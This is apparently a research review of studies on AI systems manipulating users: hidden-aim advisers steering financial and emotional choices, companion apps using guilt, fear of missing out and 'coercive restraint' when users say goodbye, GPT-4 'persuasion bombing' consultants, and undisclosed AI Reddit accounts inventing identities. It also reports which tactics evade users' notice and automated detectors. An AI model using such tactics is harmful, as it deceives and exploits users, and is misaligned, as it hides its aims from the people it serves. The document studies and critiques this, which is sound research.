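Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade participants to favour one side of a policy debate, one of two investment funds or one of two invented food supplements, without disclosing its goal. The researchers told one version to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave the goal-only version no such instructions and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead of chatting.

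Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, collected a dataset called PUPPET from 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The model had a harmful hidden aim (such as making the person depend on it), a hidden aim meant to benefit the person, or no hidden aim. Each of these three versions was tested with and without access to the person's profile, making six conditions. Before and after the chat, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support".

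### How far people moved

Sabour and colleagues counted a harmful move whenever someone switched from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. They report percentages, which can be converted to odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 4 means the odds of a harmful move were four times as high as with the neutral adviser.

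| Decisions | Adviser | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the good option | Odds ratio for a harmful move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 1 |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 4.0 |
| Financial | Tactic-equipped | 59.6% | 4.4% | 3.7 |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 1 |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 5.0 |
| Emotional | Tactic-equipped | 41.5% | 13.0% | 4.8 |

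The paper's abstract gives different figures for finance, 62.3% for the manipulative adviser and 35.8% for the neutral one, which would lower the odds ratio to about 3. The table's figures are probably right, because they add up to 100% when the share of people who didn't move is included.

People mostly moved toward the option the manipulative adviser promoted. In financial decisions, that option's rating rose from 5.54 to 7.04 out of 10 with the manipulative adviser, but only from 5.53 to 5.74 with the neutral one. In emotional decisions, it rose from 5.75 to 7.19 with the manipulative adviser and fell slightly with the neutral one. Each person made three decisions, so the results aren't fully independent, but the effect remained strong in a statistical model that allowed for this.

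The manipulative adviser had about the same influence in financial and emotional matters. Compared with the neutral adviser, it raised harmful moves by 33 percentage points in finance and by 30 in emotional matters. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial matters, because harmful moves were more common there across all three advisers (49.4%, compared with 32.2% in emotional matters). But harmful moves were also more common in financial matters with the neutral adviser.

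Results in the Google DeepMind experiments varied more by subject. The next table shows how many of the people whose initial opinion was opposed to the adviser's goal switched sides.

| Subject | One-sided cards | Goal-only adviser | Adviser told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were also written to persuade, so the table shows how much a chat adds to one-sided reading. It would understate the effect of steering compared with neutral advice. In the health domain, the cards were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

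Actions changed less than opinions did. In the policy experiments, 40% of people who talked to the cue-using adviser agreed to sign a petition that matched its goal, compared with 39% of those who talked to the goal-only adviser and 34% of those who read cards. About 15% of people in both chat groups gave up part of their payment for a donation that matched the goal, compared with 12% of those who read cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

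In the PUPPET conversations, ratings changed by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction, which makes the influence look larger than it was. *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a summary of the study from DeepLearning.AI, gives a median change of 3.3 points, so a minority of large changes raised the average considerably. Every participant had a conversation, so it is also unknown how much the ratings would have changed if people had simply rated a second time without one.

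### Who became suspicious

Sabour and colleagues asked participants open questions about how helpful the adviser was and what they thought of it overall, then counted the answers that mentioned signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive. They did not ask participants whether the adviser had tried to steer them.

| Decisions | Adviser | Found it helpful | Mentioned signs of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
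| Financial | Neutral | 97.5% | 0% (0 of 40) |
| Financial | Manipulative | 86.8% | 13.2% (5 of 38) |
| Financial | Tactic-equipped | 78.9% | 28.9% (11 of 38) |
| Emotional | Neutral | 87.2% | 2.6% (1 of 39) |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 86.5% | 8.1% (3 of 37) |
| Emotional | Tactic-equipped | 75.6% | 9.8% (4 of 41) |

Only one of the 79 people with a neutral adviser volunteered a false suspicion, so a person who volunteered a suspicion was probably right. People who said nothing may also have noticed something.

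The researchers take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that most people were unaware of the manipulation. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that they are being pushed and still find the advice useful, as some of Shi and colleagues' interviewees did. In finance, people also rated the tactic-equipped adviser reliably less helpful than the neutral one.

The calculation used for the book experiment gives a better estimate. In finance, the manipulative adviser changed at least 33% of all decisions, while people who voiced suspicion made only 13% of all decisions. Even if it changed every one of theirs, the other changed decisions, about 20% of the total, must have come from people who said nothing. The equivalent figure for emotional decisions is 21%. These estimates come from small groups, but they suggest that much of the steering worked on people who never voiced suspicion.

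The researchers measured reactance, a dislike of being told what to do, as a personality trait before the experiment. It did not predict harmful moves in either kind of decision. This may be because the advisers seldom provoked it. Urgency and guilt trips together made up only 5.4% of the tactic-equipped adviser's replies in finance and 5.4% in emotional matters. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people notice overt pressure.

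Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate eight statements about the chatbot, none of which mentioned manipulation. The two closest to the topic were that it gave "a balanced and objective perspective" and that its main priority was helping the user make the best decision for themselves.

In the policy experiments, people rated the goal-only adviser 3.70 out of 5 for balance and the cue-using adviser 3.50. With about 1,200 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so manipulative wording may have made the adviser seem slightly less balanced. Both scores were still above the midpoint of the scale, even though both advisers had instructions to argue for one side. Helpfulness ratings were nearly identical, at 4.25 and 4.24.

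### Why a list of tactics might make people suspicious

In finance, the number of people who mentioned signs of influence rose from 5 to 11 when the adviser had a list of tactics. This could be due to chance (p = 0.27, corrected for multiple comparisons), though a real increase would be plausible.

Participants choosing a product could see a written budget and a description of each option. The adviser that had been given persuasion tactics drew attention away from drawbacks in 23.1% of its financial replies, reframed drawbacks as benefits in 15.8% and invented evidence in 3.9%. The examples the researchers gave it included "Let's not focus on the price right now," which is an odd suggestion to make to someone who has just read that they have a fixed budget.

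The tactics did not lead to more harmful moves, perhaps partly because few people were left to sway. After talking to the ordinary manipulative adviser about a purchase, people still put the good option first or tied for first in only about 15% of cases. This can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was 37% in emotional matters and the tactics added nothing there either.

Some tactics may have persuaded some people but put others on guard. There is slight evidence of this in the finance ratings, where the good option's rating fell by 1.34 points with the tactic-equipped adviser and by 0.60 with the ordinary manipulative one. But after correction for multiple comparisons, final ratings did not differ reliably between the two advisers.

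The ordinary manipulative adviser may also have used many of the same tactics. It was instructed to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before picking a strategy, and a model trained on human writing can think of flattery without a list. Sabour and colleagues argue that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a model with a hidden objective and instructions to exploit people's weaknesses does as well without a list of tactics as with one.

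The goal-only adviser in the Google DeepMind policy experiments is a better test of the broader claim because its instructions forbade deception. It still changed more minds than the one-sided cards. However, an adviser that keeps to the facts and argues one side may be persuading people rather than manipulating them, even if it hides its goal. No adviser stated its goal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hiding the goal from the effect of the conversation.

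### Why emotional advice may hide steering better

Across the two manipulative versions combined, 16 of 76 people mentioned signs of influence in financial decisions, compared with 7 of 78 in emotional ones. The difference is barely statistically significant, and nobody planned the comparison in advance. Still, the steering worked about equally well in both areas, so it would matter if people noticed it less in one of them.

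One likely reason is that emotional advice is harder to check. A shopper can compare a price with a budget, but someone who has fallen out with a friend has no such figure for judging whether "take some time for yourself" is good advice or encourages them to avoid the problem. The harm also depends on what the adviser leaves out. Venting to someone may help if it leads to a conversation with the friend, but the harmful option in the experiment suggested only venting.

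The tactics also suited emotional conversations, where 45.8% of the tactic-equipped adviser's replies tried to attach pleasant feelings to the harmful option and another 15.3% used charm. Many people want reassurance and warmth when they describe a painful problem, so an adviser who talks about happiness sounds kind in a conversation about self-esteem, even though the same talk would sound like a sales pitch for a fitness tracker.

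The third reason may be specific to this experiment. It's easy to imagine who gains when a financial adviser recommends an expensive product, but much harder to see who gains when someone blames themselves for criticism at work. Participants who looked for a motive would have found none, because the researchers had just chosen a harmful option and awarded points for it. Friestad and Wright's theory predicts little suspicion here.

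Real emotional advisers could have a more obvious motive, such as selling a subscription or keeping the user in the app. Researchers could test how much the motive matters by having one adviser steer people towards avoiding a problem and another steer them towards a paid course on it. If people became as suspicious of the second adviser as they were of the product advisers, the missing motive would explain much of the difference. If they didn't, emotional advice itself would probably make manipulation harder to notice.

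### Three times the manipulative cues, about the same effect

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues as well as changes of opinion. They looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, which exaggerate or invent dangers
- othering and maligning, which divide people into groups and blame one of them unfairly
- doubt about the user's surroundings, such as other people, institutions or the news
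- doubt about the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

An AI judge searched the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the adviser told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the goal-only adviser. The most common cues were fear, guilt, and othering and maligning.

The cue-using adviser produced manipulative replies more than three times as often as the goal-only adviser, but it did not do reliably better on any of the four policy outcomes (a stronger opinion, a changed opinion, a signature or a donation). Small differences are hard to rule out, but the extra cues clearly didn't bring a proportionate gain.

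Manipulative instructions helped the adviser persuade people in some of the other experiments. In finance, 49% of people who already leaned towards the promoted fund moved much further towards it with the cue-using adviser, compared with 42% with the goal-only adviser. In health, the cue-using adviser changed the minds of 55% of those who had preferred the other supplement, compared with 41% for the goal-only adviser. It's unclear whether the cues made the difference, because the researchers had tested their judge only on policy and did not count cues in these conversations. Participants in the health experiment also found the cue-using adviser more knowledgeable and helpful, which may have made it more persuasive.

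The similar results in policy may mean that most of the influence came from arguments, which both advisers could supply. A cue also replaces other content that might have persuaded more people, as when an adviser writes a paragraph about guilt instead of giving a useful fact.

### Fear and guilt, othering and doubt

The researchers also compared conversations with and without particular cues. Beliefs and behaviour changed less in conversations with appeals to fear and guilt, while beliefs changed more in conversations with othering and doubt about the user's surroundings. These results bear most directly on which tactics work, and they fit what one might expect if people resist overt pressure and accept quieter tactics.

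When an assistant uses guilt, it accuses the user, who may get annoyed and argue back. With othering, the accusation falls on somebody else, and the user is flattered by being placed on the better side. Othering is also close to an identity appeal, because it presents an opinion as a matter of which group the user belongs to. Casting doubt on the news or a government department likewise puts no direct pressure on the user. This explanation fits fear less well, since a warning about crime need not accuse anyone, but people have heard many exaggerated warnings and may have learned to discount them.

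However, the correlations are a poor basis for such a conclusion because they could easily be tiny. About 1,000 people in the chat groups started out opposed to the adviser's goal, and in a sample of that size a correlation of 0.06 is enough for statistical significance. A cue with that correlation would account for less than half a percent of the variation in who changed their mind.

The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes would give 32 correlations, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. They probably ran fewer tests because they left out rare cues, but some correlations could still look significant by chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

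A more serious problem is that the user's behaviour can affect which tactic the model chooses. If someone keeps rejecting the case for facial recognition, the model may turn to guilt because its arguments have failed, and the person may leave still unconvinced. Guilt would then be correlated with failure without having caused it. Similarly, someone who already distrusts the police may say so early on. This may prompt the model to cast doubt on the police, but the person's distrust already made them easy to persuade.

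The debate topic could also distort the results. A debate about tax breaks for private schools is more likely to prompt othering, such as remarks about a wealthy minority, than one about high-speed rail, where there are fewer people to blame. If opinions about schools were also easier to change, othering would look effective even if it had no effect. People in the three countries also differed in how readily they changed their opinions, signed petitions and donated.

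These results depend on the AI judge labelling the cues correctly. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples. The researchers also tested it on replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, most of them borderline. It agreed with ordinary human raters on only 57.3% of these.

The human raters were not a firm standard either. In a small sample of the difficult cases, the researchers measured agreement about what counted as a manipulative cue, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts and the AI judge scored 0.15, while experts and ordinary people scored −0.046, which is no better than chance.

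Random labelling mistakes would usually weaken a correlation rather than create one. But the judge might read the same sentence as more of a guilt trip when the user has just objected to it, which would again correlate guilt with failure. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomize which cue the adviser uses and when, so that the user's resistance could not affect the choice. Even then, the results might not carry over from a policy debate to a companion app that uses guilt to stop someone from leaving.

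### Text that looks manipulative and text that moves people

Shen and colleagues tested whether automated tools that detect manipulation can also estimate how much a conversation changes someone's beliefs. Their PUPPET taxonomy classifies manipulation by how hidden the influence is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the individual. It groups the ways of exploiting weaknesses into appeals to emotion, appeals to social norms, and tactics that affect attention or how people process information. A message about what other parents do would probably count as an appeal to social norms.

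The taxonomy has separate criteria for whether the influence is wrong: who benefits, how vulnerable the person is and whether they can undo the decision. The methods alone don't settle this, because a chatbot could use the same ones to secretly encourage a lonely person to text a friend or to rely on the chatbot.

The researchers had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using the instructions from several existing detection tools. They then compared each score with how much the person's rating had changed.

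| What the tool scores | Correlation with the size of the belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Whether the text uses an unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Deception | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, from a tool made for courtroom transcripts | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, from a tool made for film dialogue | −0.022 |

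Only the overall persuasiveness score was reliably linked to belief change, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The sample was large enough that a moderate correlation between belief change and any other score would almost certainly have shown up. The tools' labels may still be accurate, because a detector can correctly flag a guilt trip that persuades nobody.

However, the size of the change is an imperfect measure of influence because it ignores direction. Someone who sees through a sales pitch and lowers their rating by 20 points counts the same as someone who falls for it and raises theirs by 20. If manipulative wording persuaded some people and provoked others, the measure could show a large effect without showing whether the adviser succeeded. Some of the conversations also had no hidden aim, so some of the change may have come from good advice.

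The gap is still plausible for other reasons. A detector for guilt, threats or lies could easily miss the one-sided caveats that best predicted shoppers' choices in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. People also differ in which arguments they have already heard. A tool that labelled every tactic correctly could therefore leave a user with little idea of how much the conversation had influenced her.

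The main PUPPET results concern whole conversations, so they don't show whether an appeal to social norms sways people more than an appeal to emotion. The study could have compared tactics by randomly assigning a single one to each adviser, but it didn't.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than for any of the detection tools. GPT-4o did best, and giving the models information about the person's background and personality made no consistent difference. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the adviser had both a harmful aim and the person's profile, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers suggest that the steering was easier to recognize in those conversations. All four models did worst when the adviser had the profile and a benevolent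 aim.

The comparison favours the models' predictions, because the models also received each person's starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise, and people who give extreme ratings tend to give less extreme ones the second time, whatever the adviser does. A model could therefore predict some of the change from the starting rating without understanding the conversation. Researchers could measure this by predicting the change from the starting rating alone, then checking how much accuracy improves when the conversation is added.

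## Audits of real products: pressure from companion apps and work assistants

Researchers gave the advisers in these experiments their hidden aims. To learn what products on the market do without such instructions, researchers audit them by sending scripted messages and recording the replies. One audit checked whether companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, openly pressure users when they try to leave.

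### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. The share rose above half in very long conversations. A goodbye gives the company a clear signal that a user is about to leave, and many companion apps earn more when people stay, through advertisements, subscriptions or paid extras.

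For the audit, GPT-4o played the user in conversations with Flourish and five other apps. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two of the researchers sorted all 1,200 by hand, with very high agreement.

Flourish never used a manipulative tactic. Of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps, 374 (37.4%) contained at least one. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai.

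| Tactic | What the reply does | Replies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer, usually with a question | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 58 |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as if the user cannot leave without permission | 50 |
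| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent one | 12 |

These counts, calculated from the published percentages, add up to 401, presumably because some replies used two tactics. The most common tactic is also the most debatable, since a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" too. But at least 246 replies, about a quarter, used another tactic.

The audit does not show why the apps replied as they did. On three of them, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may already have had possessive personalities. De Freitas and colleagues take the absence of manipulative replies from Flourish as a sign that an app's purpose matters, but one app is weak evidence. How the apps make money doesn't fully explain the differences either, because Chai carried advertisements and had a much lower rate of manipulative replies than ad-free Replika.

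If people say goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations and the app answers 37.4% of goodbyes with a manipulative tactic, then roughly 4% to 9% of conversations contain one. People who talk for longer would see these replies more often, because they say goodbye more often.

### How long the replies kept people

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and picked one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or a manipulative reply taken from the audit. People could then click a button to leave, or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

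The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, 50 for each tactic, and noted whether the person was polite, curious or openly negative. A message could fit more than one of these categories.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Polite | Curious | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| Fear of missing out: she wants "to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 22% | 100% | 4% |
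| Coercive restraint: she grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 44% | 13% | 33% |
| Pressure to respond: she "didn't even get an answer" | 55 | 1.46 | 39% | 24% | 11% |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 55% | 11% | 6% |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 54% | 2% | 21% |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The hint about one more thing produced almost 16 times as many messages as the plain farewell, an increase of about three messages, and added about 82 seconds. The multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone answered the plain farewell. Some of the increase occurs because people have to reply to find out what the one more thing is.

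After the chat, people rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people who saw the hint stayed longer and wrote more messages and words. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with short, irritated replies. Because the ratings came after the chat, someone who had spent a minute arguing may have remembered being angrier than she was at first.

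Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects, although Jessie's plea that she needed the user looks designed to make the user feel guilty. Strong guilt appeals in advertising had also made working mothers more hostile than guilty. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that people would feel guilty after only 15 minutes with a companion, and a plea might work very differently on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

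Of the people who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Some were blunt ("You can't stop me"), but many answered politely, as if Jessie were a person they didn't want to offend. One person whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed offered to talk again after eight that evening. A polite answer doesn't show that someone missed the tactic, and these percentages exclude people who noticed it and left without replying.

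The hint also worked after only a short chat. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it had the same effect after five minutes as after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

### Which tactics people resented

Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app, in which the chatbot answered a goodbye in one of the same five ways or with a neutral reply. They rated, out of 100, whether they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, and whether the company was liable and deserved a lawsuit.

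| Reply | Would stop using it | Would criticise it | Company is liable | Company deserves a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Coercive restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |

Replies that used neediness or restraint were rated reliably worse than the neutral reply on every measure. Pressure to respond made people more inclined to leave the app and criticise it, but not to blame the company. Premature exit raised only the liability rating, and one difference of that size among twenty comparisons could easily be chance.

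The hint at something more did no reliable harm to the company on any measure, although it had kept people in the live chats longest. People rated all five replies, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral one, so they seem to have recognised the tactic when asked about it and not minded much. De Freitas and colleagues, who collected these ratings, suggest instead that such tactics go undetected.

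The comparison may still make the hint look better than it is. The neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which could have put people off by itself. The readers also only imagined using the app, so none of them had spent time waiting to hear something that turned out to be trivial.

Coercive restraint caused the most resentment among readers, yet it kept people in the live chat longer than any other tactic except the hint. One reason is that people spent time complaining. Someone who calls Jessie a weirdo has sent another message, which a company that measures engagement by messages would count as a success. People also kept talking out of politeness, even after they had decided to leave.

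Leaving a chat is also a different decision from leaving an app. Someone might stay for a minute to tell a companion off, then delete the app the same evening. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because the people who stayed were not the ones who predicted they would quit, and nobody tracked whether anyone came back.

Some participants recognised the pressure without prompting. After the first live experiment, one posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other participants called their chatbot "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to former partners. People who hadn't noticed anything, or didn't care, would have had little reason to join in.

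### Blunt, polite and seemingly accidental advice

The companions' replies differed in content as well as tone, so they don't show what bluntness does by itself. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) kept the aim of the chatbot's message the same and varied the phrasing. In the study, 158 Americans imagined two situations in which they were about to go against good advice, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot the plan, and GPT-4o wrote a reply meant to change their mind.

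The direct chatbot told people what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third used "verbal leakage", in which a speaker seems to let a criticism slip and then softens it. It described one planned purchase as "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV".

| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
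| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers that showed no change of plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers that showed a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The remaining answers showed some reconsideration but no commitment. Politeness therefore led to three times as many changes of plan as direct orders did. It also made the chatbot seem less manipulative, since the scale for threats to freedom measured whether people thought the message had tried to manipulate or pressure them. All three chatbots steered people towards the same behaviour, but people seem to have judged the steering largely by its tone.

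Even the direct chatbot caused only mild irritation, with irritation scores well below the middle of the scale. Several people said it had an agenda. One wanted to watch television to spite it, but admitted that its advice to go to bed was right.

Verbal leakage made people about as angry as direct orders did, but they still found it more persuasive. Some heard a sarcastic friend holding them to their own goals, while others felt shamed. Anger at a message therefore doesn't reliably predict that it will fail to persuade. Some people found the polite chatbot bland, and one expected to forget its advice. A single conversation can't show whether polite advice would remain the most persuasive over several weeks.

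Some of the advantage of politeness over bluntness may come from the reasons the chatbots gave. The direct chatbot was told that it didn't need to give reasons, whereas the other two could add, for example, that a salad would be healthier. One researcher, who didn't know which chatbot each person had used, judged from the written answers whether people had changed their plans. Cox and colleagues also treated each person's two answers as independent, but the difference between styles would probably still be statistically significant after a correction, because the p-value would be about .035 even if the second answers added no information.

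The results fit Akbulut and colleagues' finding that beliefs changed less in conversations that used guilt and fear. The dietary chatbot succeeded only if people agreed to do what it suggested, while any reply to Jessie counted as engagement, even an insult. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict with the companion experiment, where the bluntest reply, grabbing the user's arm, increased engagement.

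### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

People can also face pressure when they question an assistant's work. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*). Seventy-two of them tried to check the model's output by asking it to justify its answer or by pointing out problems.

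Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes how the model usually defended its first recommendation when consultants challenged it. It first added statistics and other supporting material. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After more challenges, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly remarks that treated the consultant as a partner. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

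The model kept pushing after the user had objected, which in one sense is overt pressure, but each message could pass for help. An analyst who asks for justification expects figures, and an apology seems like ordinary courtesy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions large volumes of unrequested data and analysis that could overwhelm users. A consultant might find that tiring without thinking of it as a tactic.

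Walsh reports no measure of whether the consultants saw the escalation as pressure. They evidently doubted the answer, since they checked it, but they could have done so without noticing how the model was defending it. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says that users end up either persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Users who were beaten down would know that the model had worn them down, while those who were persuaded might have noticed nothing, yet the two groups' chat logs could look much the same.

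The model is also old. Downes (2026) points out that it was the 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the study provides little evidence about how often a current assistant would behave this way. He also doubts that the task had a correct answer. Walsh writes that the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but when the evidence supports a recommendation, a good analyst would also defend it with more evidence.

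### Persuasion in everyday answers

An audit of newer models found much less cause for concern. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The conversations began with questions from Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. The simulated users then responded in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or correcting the model. The models had instructions to be persuasive in half the conversations and only minimal instructions in the rest.

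Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques. The models were not told to persuade, but 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% and framing, which means presenting information selectively, in 34.3%. Encouragement and evidence were also among the six most common techniques, but compliments were not. The models gave compliments about as often as people on Reddit did. The models complimented users more often when they told a personal story.

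On mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement can be what a distressed person needs, but people can also fail to question it when it does harm, as with the praise for stopping medication in Shi and colleagues' interviews.

Poungpeth and colleagues compared the models with 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Only 63.4% of the comments contained a persuasion technique, and 22.6% appealed to logic. Longer replies have more room for techniques, which may explain part of the gap. The commenters relied more than the models on negative emotions and personal experience, and only the commenters made threats. Time pressure was rare or absent in the models' replies. Users therefore seem much less likely to meet overt pressure when they ask a general assistant an ordinary question than when they say goodbye to a companion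 app.

The models used a similar mix of techniques whether the simulated user agreed, argued or corrected them, which doesn't look like persuasion bombing. But the 3,000 conversations without persuasive instructions averaged only about 2.6 labelled replies, which is hardly enough for a three-step escalation. The researchers also counted techniques without checking whether the model stuck to its answer.

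When the assistant was instructed to persuade, appeals to logic rose to 77.4% and framing to about 53%, while replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. A person who saw only one conversation would have little chance of noticing this drop, because she would have to notice that the assistant hadn't asked a question that encouraged her to reflect.

### Exposure and recognition

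Audits can show how often a product uses a tactic under the researchers' test conditions. Combined with an experiment, they can also suggest which tactics matter most. Fear of missing out appeared in only 58 of the 1,000 companion replies, fewer than half as many as premature exit. But it kept people for about 82 extra seconds, compared with 27 for premature exit. Multiplying frequency by effect gives an average of 4.8 extra seconds per goodbye for fear of missing out and 3.5 for premature exit. The less common tactic, which also caused no measurable resentment, would take up more of people's time overall. This assumes that the one wording tested in the experiment is typical of its category.

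Neither audit can show what people recognise, because a language model played the user in both. The researchers, or a model following their definitions, assigned the labels, and ordinary users might judge the same replies differently. The everyday audit also counts giving reasons as a persuasion technique, although giving reasons isn't manipulation. By that standard, only three replies used no persuasion technique, which is too few to measure anyone's false alarms.

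## Identity appeals and hidden argument in political persuasion

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts claimed a specific identity, such as being a trauma counsellor. The audits of companion apps and general assistants had used simulated users, but these accounts wrote to real people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

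For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, a judge model picked the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic. For others, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts. A third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on forum comments that had changed people's minds.

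The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The team's paper remains an unpublished draft. Reddit banned the AI accounts but let the moderators release the accounts' comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532 of them.

### How often the accounts used identity

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label cases where the account claimed an identity of its own ("adoption") or referred to the identity of the person it was answering ("targeting").

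| Use of identity | Comments (of 1,532) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 657 | 42.9% |
| Targeting | 707 | 46.1% |
| Either | 1,030 | 67.2% |
| Both (calculated from the other rows) | 334 | 21.8% |

The targeting figure is probably too high. In one published example, the model labelled a reply about mental health diagnoses as targeting because it mentioned teenagers. In another, about relations between the US and Europe, it picked out "American tourists" and "Europeans". The comments discuss these groups, but the reader may not belong to any of them. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors, so they may have intended the label to be this broad.

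Adopting an identity is an identity appeal if it claims membership in the other person's group, for example when an account poses as a veteran while talking to one. An account that poses as a lawyer in a debate about contracts is claiming expertise instead.

The coding scheme also recorded the purpose of each use of identity. A reference to the reader's identity could be used to side with them, challenge their view or change what counted as normal in the discussion. A claimed identity could supply credibility, the authority of experience, moral standing or a contrast with the reader. Jaidka and Ahmed publish no counts for these purposes, but their separate figures on authority give some idea. First-hand experience appeared in 64.7% of comments, a position in an organisation in 6.5% and formal credentials in 3.9%.

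A language model has no personal experiences, so these stories were invented. They were also hard to check, because readers can't look up whom a stranger has met the way they can ask for the source of a statistic. In one, the model wrote that it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

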